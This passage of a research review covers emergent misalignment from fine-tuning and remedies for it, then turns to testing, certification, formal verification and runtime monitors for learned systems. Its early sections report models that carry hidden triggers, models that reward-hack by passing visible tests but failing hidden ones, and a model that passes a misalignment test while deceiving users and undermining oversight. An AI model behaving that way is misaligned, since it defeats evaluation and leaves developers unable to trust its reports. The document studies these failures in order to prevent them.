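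Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, advise caution about such quick repairs. Their model, trained on risky financial advice, also recovered after about 40 good examples and then seemed to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the repaired model could become misaligned again. The study used one model and mainly one dataset, but it shows that an accidental difference between good and bad examples can affect the result.

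Removing harmful examples from the training data may not prevent misalignment. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned model answer harmless questions, filtered out any bad answers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 57.6%. When the questions were mathematics problems, it still rose to 25.6%. Earlier work calls this subliminal learning. Reading the training data would not have revealed the problem, so a developer also needs to know which model wrote the answers.

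Another method changes the training prompts but not the answers. Tan and colleagues call it inoculation prompting. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and it then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In a second run, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only. When tested without that instruction, the model reliably answered in French. Because the instruction already prompted the model to use Spanish, the Spanish examples did less to train it to answer in Spanish generally.

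Mentioning bad behaviour in the training prompt can also reduce emergent misalignment. When the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was added during training, models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers elsewhere. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention any bad behaviour did not have this effect. However, a later prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in the protected models.

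Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer a reason why the training prompt affects how widely a behaviour spreads. They trained 120 models on four behaviours under 15 different prompts, then tested each model under the other prompts. Behaviours spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default one. In Qwen3-4B, distance from the default had a correlation of 0.72 with how narrowly the behaviour spread. Mentions of goblins spread widely if the model learned them under "You are a helpful assistant", but could stay confined under a more unusual prompt. Unusual prompts do not always confine a behaviour, however. OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona, and goblins began to appear in its chatbot's other conversations.

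Zhao and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting from a reference persona during training. They tested it on reward hacking, in which a model writes code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

Developers can also restrict which parts of the network change. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the last three layers, the slope β from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three. So once a model had learned the behaviour well, training the later layers spread less of it to other fields. The choice of layers made no difference for flattery.

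### Does pretraining usually select the intended behaviour?

However, these experiments use deliberately bad data, and there is good evidence that broad pretraining normally leads a model to the behaviour its developers want. Domingues and colleagues' control models, which were trained on good answers, stayed almost free of misalignment. Even after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to about 80% of unrelated questions.

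Good behaviour also seems to spread more easily than bad. When Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good answers, examples from almost any of their 12 combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whatever task had caused it. Copies of misaligned models recovered almost completely when an aligned model taught them, whereas aligned models only partly adopted the behaviour of a misaligned teacher. Askin and colleagues suggest that the extensive safety training these models had already received may explain the difference, which would mean that it does not come from pretraining alone.

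Pretraining makes the intended behaviour a reasonable first guess for a model trained on good data. But the model can also learn a harmful persona from pretraining, and the behaviours that pretraining makes easier to learn may not be the ones developers want. A stronger model does not necessarily generalise more narrowly, since GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers at a higher rate than GPT-4o.

A model's usual success rate also describes only the kinds of request in the test. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a special sequence of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code whose prompts did not. On unrelated questions, the model gave aligned answers unless the sequence was present, so testing it on any number of questions without the sequence would not have exposed the problem. It had learned something like the "saferous" behaviour that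 Ebtekar and colleagues imagined, which is safe only while some condition holds. Domingues and colleagues cite other cases in which attempted remedies produced models that passed standard evaluations but misbehaved in particular contexts.

A test can miss misaligned behaviour even when the model has no hidden trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but on other tests it deceived users and undermined oversight more often than before. An internal feature linked to villainous characters had also become more active. In models trained on mixed data, this feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

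## What can be verified about behaviour on new inputs

A score of 0% on a misalignment test shows only that the model gave no misaligned answers to the questions in that test. Any claim about other inputs needs an assumption that connects them to the test results. A developer needs little more than a random sample of inputs from familiar conditions to bound how often a system fails in those conditions. Claims about unfamiliar conditions need further assumptions about the rule the system is meant to learn, its internal computations or the world it acts on.

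### Failure rates from sampled tests

A sampled test requires no knowledge of how the system works, only that the trials are independent random draws from the conditions of use. A system that fails on a share p of inputs passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 5%, and it is lower for any higher failure rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

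With no failures in n trials, the bound is about 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise it to 0.16%. If the developer then fixed the fault, they would have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

Now suppose that 1% of the system's use falls in conditions that the trials left out, such as night-time for a camera. The tests are compatible with failure on every one of those inputs, so the guaranteed bound is

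0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

Raising the number of daytime trials to 300,000 lowers this only to 1.001%. It is much cheaper to add 300 trials at night. If the system passes them all, its failure rate at night is below 1%, and the overall bound falls to 0.11%. (The confidence is then at least 90% instead of 95%, because either of the two bounds could be wrong.)

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. The evidence supports only a weak "probably", since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive three million miles without a failure. The system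 can also change the conditions. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

A failure rate is an average over ordinary use, so a low one gives little protection against people who look for failures. Someone who finds one prompt that defeats a chatbot's safety training can use it as often as they like. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release.

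Developers often combine systems to get a lower failure rate than they could show by testing. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss an obstacle only once in a million. But if the second detector misses a tenth of the obstacles the first missed, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, see little doubt that combining different designs generally helps, but say the benefit is hard to estimate in any particular case.

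### Accepting or rejecting a new population

It is often easier to collect new inputs than to find their correct answers. A hospital with a new scanner has thousands of images before any doctor has diagnosed them. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) work out what a learner can certify from new inputs without their correct answers.

Their learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from a new one. It must either reject the new population or accept it and return a classifier. The definition sets two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability:

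- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the new population is at most a chosen ε.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the first by always rejecting. The definition places no restriction on how the new inputs are distributed. It also applies to a whole population of inputs, unlike the detectors that flag single inputs.

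A learner can meet the definition by checking how many new inputs fall where the rules that fit the training data disagree. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, and the correct rule is a straight line through the centre with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The training examples show that the line's angle is between 44 and 46 degrees. All the lines that fit then give the same answers except in two wedges, each 2 degrees wide. If 0.5% of the new points fall in the wedges, any line that fits the training data is wrong on at most 0.5% of the new points. The learner can accept in that case, but it should reject if 30% fall there.

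As with the line prior for a Gaussian process, this test does not use distance from the training data. The guarantee comes from the hypothesis class, which here is straight lines through the centre.

This method alone would need an impractical number of examples when there are many inputs and the lines or planes need not pass through the centre. Klivans and colleagues therefore also compare moments, which are averages of the inputs, their squares and their products. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. For example, if two candidate rules differ by 0.1x, their average squared difference is 0.01 times the average of x². If x² averages 1 in training and 100 in the new population, the difference grows from 0.01 to 1. The learner can calculate this increase without any correct answers. When all the moments up to a high enough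 degree match, polynomials that nearly agree in training must also nearly agree on the new inputs.

The classifiers in these results are not polynomials, since their answers jump from "no" to "yes", so the proof places the correct rule between two polynomials that are close together on average, one never above it and one never below it. The computation required rises quickly with the degree. With 100 input variables, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four.

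### The assumption about answers

Unlabelled inputs can't show whether the correct answers have changed. If someone tilts the toy-block table and brings the same mixture of blocks, the completeness condition requires the learner to accept, even though its classifier is now wrong about every cube.

Klivans and colleagues handle this with a quantity λ, the smallest sum of training error and error on the new inputs that any single rule in the hypothesis class can achieve. If one rule in the class labels both populations correctly, λ is zero. If half the blocks are cubes, λ for the tilted table is at least 0.5, because any rule is wrong about each cube on one table or the other. The guarantee allows an error of ε plus a multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid an error term proportional to λ.

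Measuring λ requires labelled examples from the new population. A hospital that can get 300 new images diagnosed may not need the theory, because it can test the classifier on them directly. If the classifier gets all 300 right, the ordinary sampling bound puts its error on the new population below 1% with 95% confidence, even if the relationship between images and diagnoses has changed.

The results also depend on the hypothesis class and on the distribution of the training inputs, such as a bell curve in every direction. Algorithms that both learn and certify exist for decision trees and combinations of straight boundaries. Certifying is much harder than learning for some other classes, such as monotone rules, under which raising an input can never turn a "yes" into a "no". Known methods learn monotone rules on d inputs in time roughly 2^√d, but any learner that must also certify needs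 roughly 2^d. With 100 inputs and constants ignored, learning takes about a thousand steps, and learning with certification takes about 10^30.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to rules that a neural network can compute and to numerical outputs. Their algorithm builds a set of features from training and new inputs together. It accepts only if every weighted sum of those features has nearly the same average square in both populations. When it accepts, the error on new inputs is at most the lowest training error in the class plus λ and ε.

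For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and suitably bounded inputs, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of inputs and 1/ε. Even for a single ReLU unit, halving the permitted error squares the part of the running time that depends on it. The guarantee also holds only if there is a limit on how large the correct answers for new inputs can be. If one input in a million has a correct answer of a million and the model predicts 0 for it, the root mean squared error is at least 1,000, yet a sample of ordinary size would probably miss that input.

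A buyer can't apply this certificate to a network that a vendor has already trained. The algorithm learns its own rule, by a form of polynomial regression, and certifies only that rule. Neural networks are the benchmark against which the algorithm is compared.

### Error bounds for smooth functions

A bound on average error allows large errors at a few points. For sufficiently smooth functions, mathematicians can bound the error at every point of a region larger than the training range. The function usually must be holomorphic, which means that around each point it equals an infinite sum of powers, even for complex inputs. Sines, exponentials and polynomials are holomorphic, but a function with a corner is not.

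If a function is holomorphic on a connected region, its exact values on any interval in that region determine it throughout the region. Assuming that the function is holomorphic therefore excludes the rule that follows the sine up to π and then stays at 0. The five-term polynomial that nearly matches the sine is also holomorphic, so the data must be precise enough to tell the two apart.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, describe the known result for one input. Suppose the training inputs run from −1 to 1, and we fit a polynomial of degree n and use it for inputs as large as ω. Define

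ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Apart from a factor of n, the error of a polynomial approximation behaves like (ζ(ω)/ρ)^n, where ρ measures how far into the complex plane the function stays holomorphic. Errors in the data can grow by a factor of up to n × ζ(ω)^n.

The function 1/(1 + x²), for example, is smooth at every real number, but its denominator is zero at the imaginary numbers i and −i, which makes ρ equal to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The table shows how each additional degree changes the two bounds, leaving out the factor of n.

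| Largest input | Approximation error multiplies by | Data errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (edge of training range) | 0.41 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.65 | 1.56 |
| 1.3 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 2.62 |

The method works up to √2, about 1.41. Beyond that, higher degrees make the bound worse, even with perfect data. This limit isn't visible in a graph of the function. Noise makes the practical limit tighter, because reducing the approximation error amplifies errors in the data. Halving the approximation error roughly doubles the effect of data errors at 1.1 and multiplies it by about 66 at 1.3.

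Older error bounds add a penalty for the distance between the training and new distributions, and this penalty doesn't shrink with more training data. If each of d inputs ranges over 0 to 1 in training and 0 to 1 + δ afterwards, the distance is about δ√d, so stretching the ranges of 100 inputs by 10% gives a penalty of order 1. Adcock and colleagues prove that for holomorphic functions of many inputs, where later inputs matter less and less, the error can fall towards zero throughout a box larger than the training range as training data accumulate. Their bound holds for any distribution inside the larger box, even one that doesn't overlap the training data.

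How far the box can extend beyond the training range depends on a smoothness ratio defined in the theory. If the error is to shrink roughly in proportion to the number of examples, the box can extend just under 3% in each direction at a ratio of 1 and about 34% at a ratio of 10. For some functions, the allowed extension grows without limit across the later, less important inputs.

In the experiments, an ordinary network was trained on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Its extrapolation error fell as training data increased, though more slowly than its error inside the training range. A network that solves fluid-flow equations showed the same pattern. The theorems, however, cover specially constructed networks, most of whose weights can take only certain fixed values, and the corresponding polynomial method generally takes too much computation to be practical. Users also seldom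 know the smoothness ratio of a real process, so they can't calculate how far beyond the training range the bound applies. The theory is more useful for explaining why some scientific models extrapolate well than for certifying a particular one. It doesn't cover processes with a threshold, such as rounding down to a multiple of ten.

### Proofs about every input in a stated set

A developer who has the finished network can analyse its calculation directly, without considering how it learned its rule. In neural network verification, the developer tries to prove that the network's output meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. The set can lie partly or wholly outside the training range.

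A small example shows how such a proof works. A network with one input x computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 for any x from 0 to 3. A quick method follows ranges through the network. The first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so y lies between −2 and 3. This is true but too loose to prove the property. The loss comes from treating the two terms as unrelated.

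A more careful method splits the problem by whether each ReLU unit is active. If x is at most 1, the second unit gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is above 1, both units are active, and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, and the same argument works for x up to a million, whatever range the training data had.

The standard real example is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers, the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One desired property is that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards it.

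In a network with 300 units that can each be active or inactive, checking every combination would mean up to 2^300 cases, about 10^90. Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made it feasible to prove properties of such networks by splitting cases only where necessary. When a property is false, a verifier of this kind can return an input that violates it, which gives the developer a specific failure to fix.

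Bloomfield and Rushby cite Reluplex as evidence that formal methods can handle networks with few inputs, but they say the networks that interpret camera images for self-driving cars are too large and complex and lack formal specifications. Faster computers would help only with the size. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so a verifier has no definition of correct pedestrian detection to check the network against. It can prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph leave the network's answer unchanged, but that proof does not extend to a different photograph.

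Even a complete proof for a collision-avoidance network covers only the advice the network gives. The aircraft could still collide if a sensor reports the wrong distance or the turn comes too late. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that without a model of the surroundings, we can verify how outputs relate to inputs, but not what happens as a result.

### Adding a model of the world

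Dalrymple and colleagues call approaches that supply this missing part "guaranteed safe AI". In these approaches, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For example, a refrigerated room for vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 degrees, with a target of 5. Every ten minutes, a learned controller reads the deviation d from the target and orders a change of c(d) degrees.

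- The world model is: next deviation = d + c(d) + u. Here u is everything the controller didn't order, such as heat from an open door, and the model assumes that u is between −1 and 1.
- The specification is that d stays between −3 and 3.
- The verifier first proves, as in the ReLU example, that for every d from −3 to 3 the controller's order would at least halve the deviation.

If the deviation is at most 2 degrees, the controller brings it to at most 1, and the disturbance raises it to at most 2 again. A room that starts within 2 degrees of the target therefore stays there forever. This proof covers every sequence of disturbances within the assumed limits, including sequences nobody has recorded.

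The range from −2 to 2 acts as a certificate. Finding such a range can be difficult in a system with many variables, but checking it is easy and only requires confirming that no single step from inside the range leaves it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on these methods, proposes training neural networks to find certificates and using a small, trusted program to check them.

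David Dalrymple's main argument for proofs is that a property can hold in every tested state and still fail in an untested one. Ruling out failures outside the training distribution therefore requires proving a claim about every state. The logic is sound, but people often accept less than certainty, and a failure rate of one in a million may be good enough. The argument is strongest where a single failure would be intolerable or where an opponent is searching for one.

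In this framework, Dalrymple and colleagues place formal proof at one end of a scale. They rank world models from none at all, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics, and verifiers from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. They also count a proved upper limit on the probability of harm as a strong guarantee.

### Is the world model good enough?

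The main objection is that a proof about a world model is only as reliable as the model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, quotes the critic Andrew Dickson on the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that the onboard software was free of certain design errors, but their proofs did not cover the physical landing or what would happen if a transistor failed.

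The vaccine room has the same weakness. Suppose the cooling unit ages and delivers only half the cooling the controller commands. Every proof about the controller remains true, because the controller hasn't changed. But in the worst case each step now removes only a quarter of the deviation. The deviation could then climb towards 4 degrees and spoil the vaccines.

Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For the room, a year is 52,560 steps, so an ε of one in 100,000 guarantees only a 59% probability of a safe year. To guarantee 99%, ε would have to be about one in five million.

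Someone also has to show that ε is that small. By the sampling bound from the start of this section, doing so with 95% confidence would take about 16 million observed steps without a violation, or one year in each of 300 rooms. Running the controller in 300 rooms for a year would support the same 99% claim directly, without a proof. The proof still has an advantage if the developer retrains the controller. They would need a new proof but could keep most of the data, because it describes the rooms and not the controller, whereas a direct test would have to start again. Engineers may also be able to use the insulation and the size of the door to bound the disturbances.

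The defenders' main reply is that a world model can be correct without being exact. The room's model assumes that opening the door changes the temperature by at most one degree, but doesn't predict when somebody will open it. That limit is enough for a proof that covers every possibility within it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by requiring safety for a whole range of behaviour instead of trying to predict what they will do.

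However, allowing for larger disturbances makes safety harder to prove. If the model allows disturbances of up to 1.5 degrees, the guaranteed range widens to 3 degrees on either side, which just meets the specification. With 2 degrees, the range widens to 4 and the proof fails, even if the room would have been safe in practice. In a complicated setting, almost no useful action may be provably safe under a model broad enough to be trustworthy.

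Critics think the model of the world behind a safety proof will be inadequate in the cases that matter most. To certify that a DNA sequence is harmless, a model would have to cover its effects on the human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Some add that a model able to tell harmful computer code from safe code would need to contain nearly as much knowledge as the AI it was checking. Defenders answer that a model needs to predict only the variables in the specification. For example, engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. This works for bridges because few things affect the load on them, but people can be harmed in so many ways that leaving out most of the world is much harder to justify.

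*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a benefit because an engineer can inspect and challenge the limit of one degree, but stating the limit doesn't make it true.

### Checking the assumptions in use

A runtime monitor can also check the world model while the system runs. It compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler backup when the two don't match.

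In the vaccine room, the monitor takes the temperature deviation that the thermometer shows and subtracts the deviation that the controller's command should have produced. The difference is u. As long as u stays within one degree, the proof applies, whatever the cause. An ageing cooling unit is harmless until its lost cooling and the other disturbances together push u past the limit, and then the monitor reports the breach.

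The monitor can detect a violation only after it has happened, so the certificate needs a margin. If the room is within 2 degrees of its target, a single disturbance of up to 2 degrees leaves it at most 3 degrees away, which is still acceptable, and the backup can take over. A larger disturbance would break the specification before the backup could respond. A related design, the black-box simplex architecture, makes this margin the main requirement. At each step it verifies only that the backup could still bring the system to safety, which requires checking just a few steps ahead. This is one answer to the complaint that proofs about the physical world can cover only short periods.

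The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the thermometer drifts slowly, each step looks normal, and the room can become dangerously warm while the monitor reports nothing. A second thermometer of a different make would help more than a more elaborate proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards that don't rely on the learned system's model of the world. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple sensor such as radar and the known dynamics of a car. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways at under 80 miles per hour. But a simple guard may brake hard unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision.

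They therefore suggest adding a layer between the main system and the emergency system. Suppose the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and would drive over it. The emergency system would detect an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. An intermediate system, also learned but different in design, could treat the object as a possible hazard earlier and change lanes. Nobody can fully assure this layer, but it only has to reduce how often the emergency brake is needed.

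Such guards require a known purpose. The developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know in advance where people will use it, so they can't list the hazards. Computer code is a partial exception, because a separate program can check a proof that the code meets its specification, however the model produced it.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why a learned world model is not enough to verify how a car will behave in new conditions. Such a model may predict the next moment of traffic very well without representing the conditions under which engineers validated the car. It may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer has to know how the car's own sensing and braking change as visibility falls, and at what point the validation evidence stops applying.

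### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

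Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled an £18 million strand to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely by May 2026. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and concentrates first on cybersecurity.

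ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team then tries to break each system. HACMS, an American military programme, is a good precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

AI has already made such proofs easier to produce. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove several security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks. When the researchers applied the same system to older versions with known flaws, it found the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified.

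Dalrymple gives urgency and faster feedback as the reasons for starting with software. The choice also avoids the critics' strongest objection, because people design computers to follow exact rules, so a world model of a program can be nearly complete. Success with software would show that AI can do the laborious part of verification. It would be much weaker evidence that anyone can build an adequate model of a hospital or an economy.

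### Putting a claim together

Engineers in fields such as aviation present evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a safety claim to the tests, proofs and assumptions behind it. The same approach works for a learned system on new inputs. An assurance case for the vaccine room would go as follows.

1. State the domain in terms that someone can check during use. "Normal operation" is too vague. "This room, with this cooling unit, starting between 3 and 7 degrees" is not.
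2. List the assumptions, with the evidence for each. Here they include the limit of one degree on disturbances, an accurate thermometer, and a deployed controller that is the same as the verified one, down to the way its computer rounds numbers.
3. Choose the kind of claim that the assumptions support. If trials in the real conditions are affordable and rare failures are tolerable, a sampled test needs the fewest assumptions. If correct answers are unavailable but the rule is known to be unchanged, a test on unlabelled inputs may be possible. A proof suits a small network with a property that someone can write down, and a claim about consequences also needs a world model. Near-boundary validation helps to choose a model, but it doesn't certify the one it chooses.
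4. Monitor the assumptions, not just the results. A room can stay at 5 degrees all winter with a failing cooling unit, and the unexplained changes in temperature would show the fault before the vaccines were at risk. Where no formula is available, people can go on checking a random sample of answers. A sample of 100 a month has a 99% chance of including at least one error if the error rate has risen to 5%, but only a 10% chance if it has risen to 0.1%.
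5. Name what voids the claim, and who must act when it happens. Retraining the controller voids the proof about its orders. Replacing the door or the cooling unit voids the evidence about disturbances. If the two thermometers disagree, the operator should switch to the backup until someone finds out which one is wrong.
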